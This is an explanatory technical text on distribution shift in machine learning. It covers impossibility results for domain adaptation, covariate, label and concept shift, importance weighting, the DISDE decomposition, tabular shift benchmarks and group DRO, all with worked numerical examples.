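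The opposite can happen with a coarser distance, such as one that compares only the probabilities of intervals. For example, among the hundred points 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the training inputs could be the 50 odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the test inputs the 50 even-numbered points, all labeled 1. The numbers of training and test points in any interval differ by at most one, so the interval's probabilities differ by at most 2 percentage points. But a classifier that has learned to answer 0 everywhere is wrong on every test point. This is a version of an example in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010).

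Benchmarks do not supply the missing specification, because each natural test set covers only one of the many possible shifts. Adding images to a test set makes the accuracy estimate for that Q more precise but gives no information about other shifts. Taori and colleagues used seven natural tests. If these were independent random draws from all the shifts a model might encounter, passing all seven would show only, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on no more than 35% of shifts. But the researchers chose the tests because earlier work had used them extensively, and four of the seven come from the same two video collections. They acknowledge that other shifts would remain a concern even if models handled these seven perfectly.

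A natural shift may also change which label is correct for a given input. The adversarial definition assumes that labels stay fixed. That assumption is often reasonable for natural photographs too, and Taori and colleagues chose test sets whose labels people had reviewed, but it is less reasonable for tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places in three tabular datasets, explains that the relationship between inputs and labels often changes in such data because important variables are missing.

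Suppose that an unrecorded factor raises the probability of a positive label from 20% to 80%. If 75% of people with identical records have the factor in the training data, 65% of their labels are positive. If only 25% have it where the model is used, 35% are positive. The factor has the same effect in both places, but the best prediction from these records changes from positive to negative, and the training data contain no sign that this could happen.

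### Two worlds with the same data

A short proof shows that no learning method, however clever, can overcome these obstacles without assumptions about the shift.

In a problem with two labels, 0 and 1, let A be a region of inputs that has probability zero under P, and let a be the share of test inputs that fall in A. The learner receives labelled examples from P and as many unlabelled test inputs as it needs. Suppose two worlds have the same P, the same test inputs and the same correct labels outside A, but each input inside A has opposite labels in the two worlds.

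The learner's data have the same distribution in both worlds, so it is equally likely to produce any given classifier f in either. On each input in A, f is right in exactly one world. If $R_1(f)$ and $R_2(f)$ are its error rates on test data in the two worlds, then

$$R_1(f) + R_2(f) \ge a.$$

The inequality still holds after averaging over the possible training samples and any random choices the learner makes, so the expected error is at least a/2 in at least one world. If all the test inputs lie in A, this lower bound is 50%, the error rate of random guessing. Neither more data of either kind nor more computing power would lower the bound.

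The cat and dog pictures illustrate this argument. The label might depend only on the animal, or a yellow pixel in the top-left corner might swap the two labels. Both rules fit the training pictures perfectly, and Aaronson and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent one nearly as easily as the other.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the puzzle in 1946. In one version, something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every green emerald seen so far is as good evidence that emeralds are grue as that they are green. Goodman argued that we can't prefer "green" just because it is simpler, since simplicity depends on the language. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" more complicated, because they would have to define it with a date.

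The proof shows that any guarantee of success on pictures with a yellow pixel has to come from a preference for some rules over others, which the training data alone cannot justify. It does not imply that networks will fail on such pictures, and nobody seriously expects a yellow pixel to change the correct label from cat to dog.

### Conditions that are not enough

Researchers had hoped that a few mild assumptions would be enough to rule out the bad world. Ben-David and colleagues tested three of them in domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, as in the proof above. Their results concern problems with two labels and a fixed class H of candidate classifiers. The assumptions are:

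- Covariate shift: any given input has the same label probabilities in training and testing.
- Similar inputs: the training and test inputs have nearly the same distribution, judged only by the events on which two members of H disagree.
- A good joint classifier: some member of H has a low error rate under both P and Q.

Assuming covariate shift and either one of the other two conditions is not enough. In both cases, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the test inputs satisfies both assumptions and, with probability at least one half, gives the learner an error rate of 50% or more.

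Each theorem has a condition on H. The theorem for covariate shift with a good joint classifier requires a region where the classifiers in H mark more than two distinct, nested sets of inputs as positive. Classifiers that compare a number with a threshold meet this condition. The theorem for covariate shift with similar inputs requires the VC dimension of H, a measure of how many labellings its classifiers can produce, to be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Any class with a finite VC dimension meets this condition if there are infinitely many possible inputs.

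The proofs use two worlds. In both, the training inputs are odd-numbered points labeled 0. The test inputs are even-numbered points, labeled 1 in one world and 0 in the other. No input occurs in both training and testing, so the covariate shift assumption holds automatically in both worlds. Ben-David and colleagues note that requiring the training distribution P to give every test input some probability would not make the assumption useful, because that probability could be so small that the input practically never appears in training.

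A 2006 result had already shown that similar inputs and a good joint classifier are sufficient together. Ordinary ERM then works, and also assuming covariate shift gives no further benefit. A developer can estimate how similar the inputs are from unlabelled data. But whether a good joint classifier exists depends on the test labels, which the developer does not have, so the developer has to justify this assumption from knowledge of the problem.

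Using unlabelled test inputs can also make a learner less accurate. One common technique, reweighting, gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Suppose that training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that every candidate classifier answers 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The correct training label is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. ERM chooses a threshold of 0.7, which has the lowest training error, 10%, and is wrong only above 0.9. Now suppose that all the test inputs are above 0.9. ERM answers 0 there, while reweighting selects a classifier that answers 1. If the test labels are 1, reweighting reduces the error rate from 100% to 0%, and if they are 0, it raises it from 0% to 100%. The learner has the same data in both cases. The second case breaks covariate shift, because the labels above 0.9 differ between training and test.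 Covariate shift would hold if the inputs above 0.9 lay on a fine grid, with training inputs at the odd points and test inputs at the even points, because no input would then need two different labels.

A learner may need a lot of data even under strong assumptions. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* studies problems with very strong assumptions about the relationship between P and Q, where a small class contains a perfect classifier for the test data. The total sample size a learner needs still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some of these settings, most of the sample can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much cheaper than labels.

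### Assumptions that choose between the worlds

Zhao concludes that a method for handling shift succeeds only if it rests on an assumption that is testable, plausible or enforced by the way people collect the data. One such assumption is that P covers everything common under Q, which Aaronson and colleagues express as a ratio. Suppose the correct labels are the same under P and Q, and any event with a probability of at least 5% under Q has at least a tenth of that probability under P. A classifier with an error of at least 5% under Q must then have an error of at least 0.5% under P. To keep the error under Q below 5%, it is therefore enough to have a training sample large enough to rule out classifiers with errors of 0.5% under P, which is roughly ten times the usual size. However, the ratio can be zero if test inputs include something that never occurs under P, such as a yellow pixel.

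Their main proposal is to assume that the correct rule is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few of the available features. "Green" needs one feature, whether the object is an emerald, while "grue" also needs the date. In their theorem, inputs have n features, the correct rule uses at most k of them, and the learner considers only rules that use at most k. With a training sample of the order of

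$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors, every such rule that fits the sample has, with high probability, an error rate of at most ε on the test distribution. Here d limits the capacity (VC dimension) of the rules on any k features. The theorem requires P and Q to agree on the features that the correct rule and the learned rule use. They may differ arbitrarily on all the others, so total variation distance can be 1.

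This deals with the yellow pixel, provided the learner has found a rule that does not use it. It is less helpful for cows and camels. Suppose every training cow stands on grass and every training camel on sand. A rule that looks only at the background fits perfectly and can be just as sparse as one that looks only at the animal. The theorem would then require each combination of animal and background to be equally common in training and testing, but these frequencies are what change. Goodman's objection also remains, because the number of features a rule needs depends on which features one treats as basic. Aaronson and colleagues partly address this with a version that counts directions in the input space and does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

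### Learning the variation from data

Even if nobody can write down how images vary, it may be possible to learn this from examples. That possibility is the most direct challenge to the claim that natural shifts cannot have a perturbation set.

Wong and Kolter start from pairs of pictures, one a changed version of the other. They train a generator g that takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and produces a changed picture. The perturbation set contains everything the generator can produce from x when z lies in a ball of radius ε:

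$$S(x) = \{\, g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

They propose two criteria for such a set. For worst-case robustness, it should contain a close approximation to each real changed picture. For average-case robustness, real changes should also be likely when one draws z at random. They prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a standard generator, meets both criteria if it is trained well enough.

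In one experiment, researchers learned a set of image changes from 12 kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 and used it for adversarial training. The resulting classifier was 89.9% accurate on three corruptions not used in training, compared with 85.0% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted images and 68.1% for one trained normally. Against the worst changes in the largest set tested, the three classifiers were 55.6%, 17.8% and 10.1% accurate, respectively.

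In a second experiment, the task was to label the materials in a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Adversarial training on the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy under the worst lighting, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. On the recorded lighting conditions, however, direct training was more accurate, at 45.2% compared with 41.7%, so it was more useful for a user who expects similar lighting.

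Once training ends, the set is precisely defined, and anyone can measure how well it approximates new pairs. But training requires pairs, which some natural shifts don't provide. A photographer can photograph the same room under two lamps, whereas a patient at a new hospital is not a changed version of any patient in the training data. Somebody also has to choose ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, it came from percentiles of z over the collected pictures.

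Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, removed the need for pairs. Their model of natural variation, G(x, δ), turns a picture x into a version under other conditions, with δ controlling the details, such as whether a street sign has a dusting of snow or stands in a blizzard. The training objective is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(f(G(x,\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

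With G(x, δ) = x + δ and a small ball for Δ, this is ordinary adversarial training. For rotation, G has a known formula. For weather, G was learned from two separate collections, such as sunny and snowy pictures of different signs, by making the distribution of transformed sunny pictures resemble that of the snowy ones.

They tested the method on street signs at severity levels from 0 to 5. They learned G from unlabelled pictures at levels 0 and 2, trained a classifier on labelled pictures at level 0 and tested it at higher levels. At level 5, it was 70.7% accurate in snow and 70.1% in haze. Ordinary training reached 60.9% and 47.5%, even though it also used labelled pictures from level 2. The learned model thus helped with more severe versions of changes it had already seen, but the experiment did not test kinds of change that nobody had thought to collect examples of.

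With this method, training on randomly chosen values of δ, or on the worst of a few random ones, generally gave better results than using gradients to search for the worst δ. This is the reverse of the usual finding for small perturbations. The size of Δ was again a choice. Robey and colleagues let each component of δ range from −1 to 1 in every experiment, and they call this choice "not fundamental". They also say that a learned model is not guaranteed to reflect natural conditions accurately.

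Matching two distributions does not determine which picture should turn into which. If stop signs and yield signs are equally common in both collections, a G that turned sunny stop signs into snowy yield signs, and sunny yield signs into snowy stop signs, would match the snowy pictures as well as a G that kept each sign's type the same. The network used to learn G separates a picture's content from its conditions, which favours the intended mapping. That preference comes from the network's design, much as the preference for "green" over "grue" comes from the choice of features.

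A later paper makes the underlying assumptions explicit. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, assume that a single transformation G(x, e) generates the inputs of every environment e from a common source, and that the transformation never affects the label. For example, hospitals may stain tissue in different colours, but the stain has no effect on whether a cell is cancerous. Under these assumptions, the worst risk over environments is

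$$\max_{e}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(G(x,e)),y\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is now outside the expectation, so all the examples share one environment, whereas in the earlier objective each example had its own worst δ. The paper says that generalising to arbitrary environments is impossible and that G may have no simple formula. Its assumptions exclude cases where the environment changes the relationship between inputs and labels, such as a version of MNIST where a digit's colour is a misleading clue to its label.

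These methods can define a precise perturbation set for some natural shifts, but they handle one kind of variation at a time, and only after someone has noticed it and collected examples. Under Taori and colleagues' definition, every picture that such a generator produces is synthetic.

### A shared framework still needs a set

Some researchers see adversarial examples as one case of distribution shift and favour a single framework for both. The mathematics for this exists. Let 𝒰 be an uncertainty set, meaning a stated collection of test distributions, and measure a model by its highest risk over the collection:

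$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(f).$$

If 𝒰 contains every distribution obtained by moving the examples of P within the perturbation set Δ, the worst-case risk over 𝒰 is the adversarial risk. If 𝒰 contains one distribution for each of several hospitals, it is the highest risk at any of the hospitals. If 𝒰 contains a single distribution Q, it is the ordinary risk under Q.

A common framework lets researchers apply techniques from one problem to the other. For example, Robey, Hassani and Pappas adapted adversarial training to snow and haze. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that adversarial robustness can serve as a proxy for robustness to natural changes, and can improve it when developers tune the training properly.

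But the shared notation does not specify which distributions belong in 𝒰. If 𝒰 contains every possible distribution, any classifier that makes even one mistake has a highest risk of 1 under 0-1 loss, since some distribution puts all its probability on that mistake. If 𝒰 contains only P, there is no distribution shift. Useful choices lie between these extremes, and different choices can rank the same models differently.

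In the cow and camel example, the choice of 𝒰 can change which classifier has the better worst-case accuracy. Suppose 𝒰 contains every place where the share of unusual pairings, m, is between 0 and some upper limit. Classifier A does better with a limit of 0.2, but classifier B does better with a limit of 0.3. The formula is the same in both cases, and the training pictures give no reason to prefer either limit.

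## Assuming which part of the distribution changes

A common way to restrict Q is to assume that part of the distribution stays the same. Any joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors, in either order:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

The joint distribution P(x, y) factors as P(x)P(y | x), where P(x) describes how often each input occurs and P(y | x) gives the label probabilities for a given input. It also factors as P(y)P(x | y), where P(y) describes how often each label occurs and P(x | y) describes the inputs that come with a given label. Strictly defined, each standard type of shift keeps one of these factors fixed.

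| Type of shift | Stays the same | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Label probabilities for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$ | Frequency of each input, $P(x)$ |
| Label shift | Inputs that come with a given label, $P(x\mid y)$ | Frequency of each label, $P(y)$ |
| Concept shift | Frequency of each input, $P(x)$ | Label probabilities for a given input, $P(y\mid x)$ |

Two hospitals differ by covariate shift if their patients differ in age but the same symptoms at the same age imply the same risk. Label shift suits cases where the label causes the input, such as an epidemic in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. Concept shift occurs when identical records have different label probabilities, as when two US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps.

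Many researchers use each term more loosely, for any shift that changes the factor listed as changing in the table, even if other factors change too. One shift can then belong to several types. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that a hidden variable affecting both inputs and labels can produce all the types at once.

Under covariate shift, the best prediction for each input is the same under P and Q, so a single model can be best under both. If concept shift changes the best prediction for some inputs, no single model can be best for those inputs under both distributions. A model may then have to do worse under one to do better under the other.

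### Importance weighting

Covariate shift also lets a developer estimate the risk under Q without any labels from Q. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss on input x, averaged over the possible labels. It is the same under P and Q, because the label probabilities are the same. For inputs with discrete values,

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)L(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big], \qquad w(x)=\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

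For continuous inputs, probability densities replace Q(x) and P(x). The developer multiplies the loss on each training example by its weight w(x) and averages the results. This procedure, called importance weighting, gives an unbiased estimate of the risk under Q if the weights are correct.

In the cow and camel example, suppose the pictures show the animal clearly and m, the share of unusual pairings, rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Usual pairings get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and unusual ones get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted training error of classifier A is 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 5 × 0.40 = 21%, and B's is 14%. These are their true error rates at m = 0.5, so weighted training selects B, whereas ERM selects A.

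Weighting changes the outcome here because both candidates are imperfect and their errors are distributed differently across inputs. A model flexible enough to give the best prediction for every input would minimise both the weighted and unweighted risks, so with enough data, weighting would make no difference.

The derivation divides by P(x), so every input that can occur under Q must also have some probability under P, which is called the overlap condition. If it fails, the training data contain no examples to weight for some of the inputs that occur under Q. The impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues use cases where the condition fails.

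The weighted estimate becomes imprecise as overlap thins, well before overlap disappears. Suppose half the pictures under Q show unusual pairings and the developer has 10,000 labelled pictures from P. Classifier A's true error rate under Q is 21% in every row of this table. The last column gives the standard error of the weighted estimate, which is the typical size of its sampling error.

| Unusual pairings under P | Expected number in the sample | Weight of each | Standard error |
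|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 1.0 points |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 3.2 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 10.0 points |
| 0.01% | 1 | 5,000 | 31.6 points |

With 10,000 labelled pictures from Q, the standard error would be 0.4 points. In the last row, more than a third of samples would contain no unusual pairings, and those samples would give an estimated error of about 1%. One unusual picture that A gets wrong would raise the estimate to about 51%. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns of this dependence on a few training points, or even one.

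The variance of importance-weighted estimates may rise sharply with the number of input features (*Stratified Learning*, 2021). For example, suppose that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that the mean of each moves by half a standard deviation. The average squared weight, which largely determines the variance, is 1.28 for one feature and about 22,000 for 40.

Very large weights are harmless if they are rare enough. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with inputs between 0 and 1, where P is uniform and Q has density −log x. The weight grows without limit as x approaches 0, but the average squared weight under P is only 2.

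The developer usually doesn't know the weights, so the method estimates them using unlabelled inputs from both distributions. It first estimates the ratio of Q to a mixture of P and Q, which cannot exceed a fixed limit, then caps this estimate and converts it into an ordinary weight. The cap rises with the amount of unlabelled data, because a cap that is too low introduces bias. In the third row of the table, capping the weights at 50 would reduce the standard error from 10 points to 1, but the estimate would centre on 3% instead of 21%.

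### Estimating new label proportions

Under label shift, the unknown part of Q is the proportion of each label, and a developer can estimate it from unlabelled data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) shows how to do this with any classifier whose pattern of mistakes is known from labelled training data. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of cows and 10% of camels as cows. If the share of cows in a new place is q, the classifier will label a share 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) of the pictures there as cows. If it labels 74% of them as cows, q must be 80%.

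With more than two labels, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. Its coefficients form the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier if the matrix is invertible. However, *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) cautions that inverting the matrix can magnify small errors. With the classifier above, an error of 1 point in the observed share changes the estimate of q by 1.25 points. If the classifier instead labelled 55% of cows and 45% of camels as cows, the same error would change the estimate by 10 points.

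### The type of shift depends on the recorded variables

The type of a shift depends on the choice of inputs. When the input shows the animal, changing m from 0.1 to 0.5 is covariate shift, because a picture of a cow on sand has the label "cow" in both places and only the frequency of such pictures changes.

Suppose instead that the dataset records only whether the background is grass or sand. The chance that an animal on grass is a cow is 0.9 at m = 0.1 and 0.5 at m = 0.5. Half the backgrounds are grass in both places, so P(x) has not changed, and the same event in the world is now pure concept shift. The best classifier for the training data, which predicts "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, falls from 90% accuracy to 50%.

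Methods that assume the wrong type of shift would not reveal the problem. Each background is equally common in both places, so importance weighting would give every example a weight of 1, and no test on unlabelled backgrounds could detect the change. The label-shift calculation would correctly put the share of cows at 50%, but this would not help.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy into causes

With some labelled data from Q, a developer can work out how much of a model's loss in performance comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relationship between inputs and labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this called DISDE. Its example is a model that predicts whether people have jobs. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but 61% accurate in Maryland.

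Let $L_P(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input x when labels follow P, and $L_Q(x)$ the same quantity when they follow Q. These can only be compared on inputs that occur in both places. DISDE therefore introduces a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common under both:

$$S(x) \propto \frac{P(x)\,Q(x)}{P(x)+Q(x)}.$$

The increase in risk then splits into three terms:

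$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[L_P]}_{\text{inputs, from } P \text{ to } S} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q-L_P]}_{\text{labels given inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[L_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[L_Q]}_{\text{inputs, from } S \text{ to } Q}.$$

The middle term compares the two label relationships on the same inputs, while the outer terms keep the label relationship fixed and change the inputs. DISDE estimates all three terms by training a second classifier to predict which distribution an input came from. With equal numbers of examples from P and Q, the weight of a training example is proportional to the estimated probability that its input came from Q. Because a probability is never above 1, these weights can't become arbitrarily large, as ordinary importance weights can.

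The remedy depends on which term is large. If the first term is large, Maryland has more people of kinds that were already hard to predict in West Virginia, and reweighting the training data may help. If the last term is large, Maryland has people of kinds that West Virginia rarely has, and the developer should collect data on them. If the middle term is large, the developer should collect new labels from Maryland or add variables. Namkoong, in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, traces the West Virginia case to a missing variable, education, which affects employment.

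DISDE can also use a summary of the input in place of the full input, and the choice can reverse the diagnosis. When m rises from 0.1 to 0.5, classifier A's error rate rises by 15.2 points, from 5.8% to 21%. If DISDE uses the full input, which is the pairing of animal and background, 4.0 points fall in the first term, 11.2 in the last, and none in the middle. If it uses the background alone, all 15.2 points fall in the middle term, and this diagnosis is as correct as the first.

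### Which kind of shift does the damage in tables

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this decomposition to tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded variables. The November 2024 revision covers natural shifts in five datasets and 60,000 method configurations. It finds that changes in the relationship between inputs and labels are the most common kind of shift, although most research has focused on covariate shift.

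The study's first version, *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, gives more detail. It also uses five datasets, from US census and traffic records. For each pair of training and test distributions, the researchers decomposed the loss of accuracy of the best configuration of XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The table shows the seven pairs they examined most closely.

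| Task | Training data → test data | Drop in accuracy | Share due to changed label relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moved home in past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
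| Severe traffic accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

The researchers created the last pair artificially, by resampling people by age to produce a covariate shift. In 87% of the 169 pairs with a drop of more than 8 points, the changed relationship accounted for over half the drop. (In the paper's introduction, the share of pairs where it was the main cause is 80%.) These figures describe shifts that caused large drops, mostly between places. The one natural shift over time in the table has the opposite pattern.

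Liu and colleagues suspected that missing variables were responsible and tested this on the move from California to Puerto Rico. None of the nine variables in the income data recorded language, and the relationship between inputs and income had changed most for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. Adding a variable for English proficiency reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. It made no significant difference for the move from California to South Dakota. Adding a variable can therefore make a harmful concept shift much milder, but which variable works depends on Q.

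A fall in accuracy also does not show that a better model was available. To check this, Liu and colleagues compare the model's error under Q with that of the best model of the same kind for Q. Their measure, relative regret, is

$$\frac{R_Q(f_P)}{\min_f R_Q(f)} - 1,$$

where $f_P$ is the model trained on P. In the background-only version of the cow example, relative regret is zero at m = 0.5, because no classifier that sees only the background can beat 50%. At m = 0.9, the trained classifier is wrong 90% of the time and the reverse rule only 10%, so relative regret is 800%. New labels would solve the problem in the second case, but in the first the developer needs a new variable. On five popular benchmarks that move from the largest demographic group to the smallest, relative regret was small, which suggests that the relationship between inputs and labels was largely the same for both groups.

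### Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones

The other main result of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* is that robust methods were no better than ordinary training. Many of these methods use distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest risk over an uncertainty set. In the seven main comparisons in the paper's first version, DRO methods were competitive in three and worse in the other four. Methods that rebalance the data or impose fairness constraints performed about as well as the XGBoost models they were built on.

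This is not quite a direct test of the robust objective, because the DRO methods used neural networks, while the strongest ordinary methods used decision trees. In a later analysis, the researchers found that the type of model and how its settings were chosen affected performance more than the uncertainty set did. Trees were competitive under Q in six of the seven comparisons, but they lost about as much accuracy from P to Q as other methods did, so their advantage may simply come from fitting P better. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt had earlier compared more than 340,000 model configurations on eight tabular datasets, and they also found that ordinary tree methods did well on subgroups, even against methods designed for robustness.

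Information about Q did help. Choosing settings with a small labelled sample from the test distribution substantially improved both DRO and tree methods. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) went further. It used a language model to convert each record into a list of numbers, trained a small neural network on those numbers, and then updated the network on 32 labelled examples from each new state. In predicting public health insurance, the update improved performance by an average of 1.2 points over all pairs of states and 5.4 points over the 500 hardest pairs. However, this method adapts the model to a known Q and gives no guarantee for other states.

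Theory also suggests that robust training needs some knowledge of the shift. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) simulated a shop that orders two products before it knows the demand. When they set the uncertainty set's radius to the true size of the shift in demand, DRO often had lower costs than ordinary training. It ordered more of the product whose shortages were more expensive, which helped if demand for that product rose but could hurt if demand rose for the other one.

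### Images, tables and TableShift

Findings from tables may not carry over to photographs. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, whereas a photograph contains nearly everything that determines its label, because people usually label it by looking at it. The relationship between photograph and label should therefore stay stable unless the labelling is careless. This argument is plausible for photographs of cows and camels, but weaker for a medical scan whose label is a diagnosis that also depended on a blood test.

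Even with ordinary photographs, a stable relationship between the label and the whole picture may not hold for the features a network learns. If these features mostly describe the background, their relationship to the label can change, as it does in tabular data. Cai and colleagues allow for this by applying DISDE to learned features. They used it on satellite images to study why a method designed to make features similar across distributions did no better than ERM.

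*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) covers a wider range of tabular problems, including hospital, education and credit data. The researchers tested 19 methods on 15 tasks, each with two possible labels. They chose only tasks where well-tuned ordinary models had a statistically significant gap between accuracy under P and under Q. For the best ordinary model, the gap ranged from 1.25 points when predicting income in a new region to 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly.

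No method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Some robust methods had smaller gaps, but only because they were less accurate under P. A smaller gap is therefore not evidence that a model is better under Q. For example, a model that falls from 80% accuracy under P to 75% under Q has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but it is less accurate under both distributions.

Gardner and colleagues also found that the gap tended to be larger when the proportions of the labels changed more. Together, accuracy under P and the change in label proportions explained 99% of the variation in accuracy under Q. This does not establish that label shift caused the gap, because label proportions can also change when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, and methods designed for label shift did not close the gap. In the earlier example of an unrecorded factor, the share of positive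 labels among people with identical records fell from 65% to 35%. Correcting for label shift would be a mistake there, because it assumes that people with a given label have the same mix of records in both places. If everyone had the same record, that assumption would hold, but the new proportions could not be estimated from the records.

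## Known groups and the worst-group objective

Group robustness applies the idea behind label shift, that only proportions change, to finer divisions of the data. A group is a part of the data that a recorded attribute identifies, such as pictures of cows on sand. Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of k groups,

$$P = \sum_{g=1}^{k} \alpha_g P_g,$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group g and $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training data. A test distribution may have any other shares $q_g$, as long as they are non-negative and add up to 1, but each $P_g$ stays the same. The uncertainty set 𝒰 contains all the mixtures of this kind.

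### The worst mixture contains only one group

If $R_g(f)$ is the model's risk within group g, its risk under a mixture Q is the weighted average of these risks. A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, and it equals that term when the corresponding group has all the weight. Therefore

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}} R_Q(f) = \sup_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{k} q_g R_g(f) = \max_{g} R_g(f).$$

This objective replaces an infinite collection of test distributions with k numbers, each of which a developer can estimate from labelled examples of a single group. It does not depend on the training shares $\alpha_g$. Researchers usually report the result as worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst.

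In the cow and camel example, the groups are the four combinations of animal and background. Suppose each classifier's accuracy depends only on whether the pairing is usual or unusual. Worst-group accuracy is then 60% for classifier A and 80% for classifier B, so the worst-group objective selects B. We no longer need to choose an upper limit for m, the share of unusual pairings, because 𝒰 now allows every value up to 1.

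### Choosing groups instead of probabilities

This result requires no assumption about how often each value of m occurs. If environments differ only in their group proportions, B is at least 80% accurate in all of them, so it is at least 80% accurate on average for any distribution Π over environments. The corresponding guarantee for A is 60%. Despite B's better guarantee, A has the higher average accuracy if m averages less than about 0.23, so a user who cares only about the average should choose A in that case.

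The developer also has to decide how to divide the data into groups, and this decision can determine which classifier ranks best. The table compares different ways of dividing the training pictures, where m = 0.1.

| Groups | Worst-group accuracy of A | Worst-group accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Cows, camels | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Grass, sand | 94.2% | 90.8% |
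| Each combination of animal and background | 60% | 80% |
| Every picture separately | 0% | 0% |

Grouping the pictures by animal alone or by background alone favors the same model as ordinary accuracy, because a tenth of the pictures in each group are unusual pairings. B ranks higher only if the developer groups by both attributes at once, which developers usually do because they suspect that the background will mislead the model. Choosing these four groups means assuming that their proportions may change without limit and that nothing else will change. With an average over environments, the developer would express the same kind of knowledge through Π.

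In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) prove that if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, and some technical conditions hold, a model with the lowest worst-group risk also has the lowest average risk under one particular mixture of the groups. Worst-group training is then equivalent to average-case training with that mixture as Q. The group proportions in this Q depend on how difficult the groups are for the model, and need not resemble those in any real place.

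The equivalence can fail for neural networks because their losses are non-convex. Suppose there are two groups and three candidate models. The first model has a loss of 0 on one group and 1 on the other, the second has the reverse, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third has the lowest worst-group loss. But for any mixture of the groups, one of the first two has an average loss of at most 0.5, so no choice of weights would select the third.

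### The group DRO algorithm

Sagawa and colleagues' training method, group DRO, minimises the highest average loss over the groups in the training data. It keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, draw a training example from it and compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
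3. Change the model's parameters in the direction that reduces ℓ, with a step proportional to the new $q_g$.

For example, suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, the step size is 0.1 and the loss is 2. The algorithm multiplies the chosen group's weight by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Rescaling then brings that weight to 0.29 and the others to 0.24. A group whose loss stays high keeps gaining weight, so its examples have more influence on the model. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. For convex losses, they prove that the worst-group loss of their version approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Their version takes about as long to run as ordinary training.

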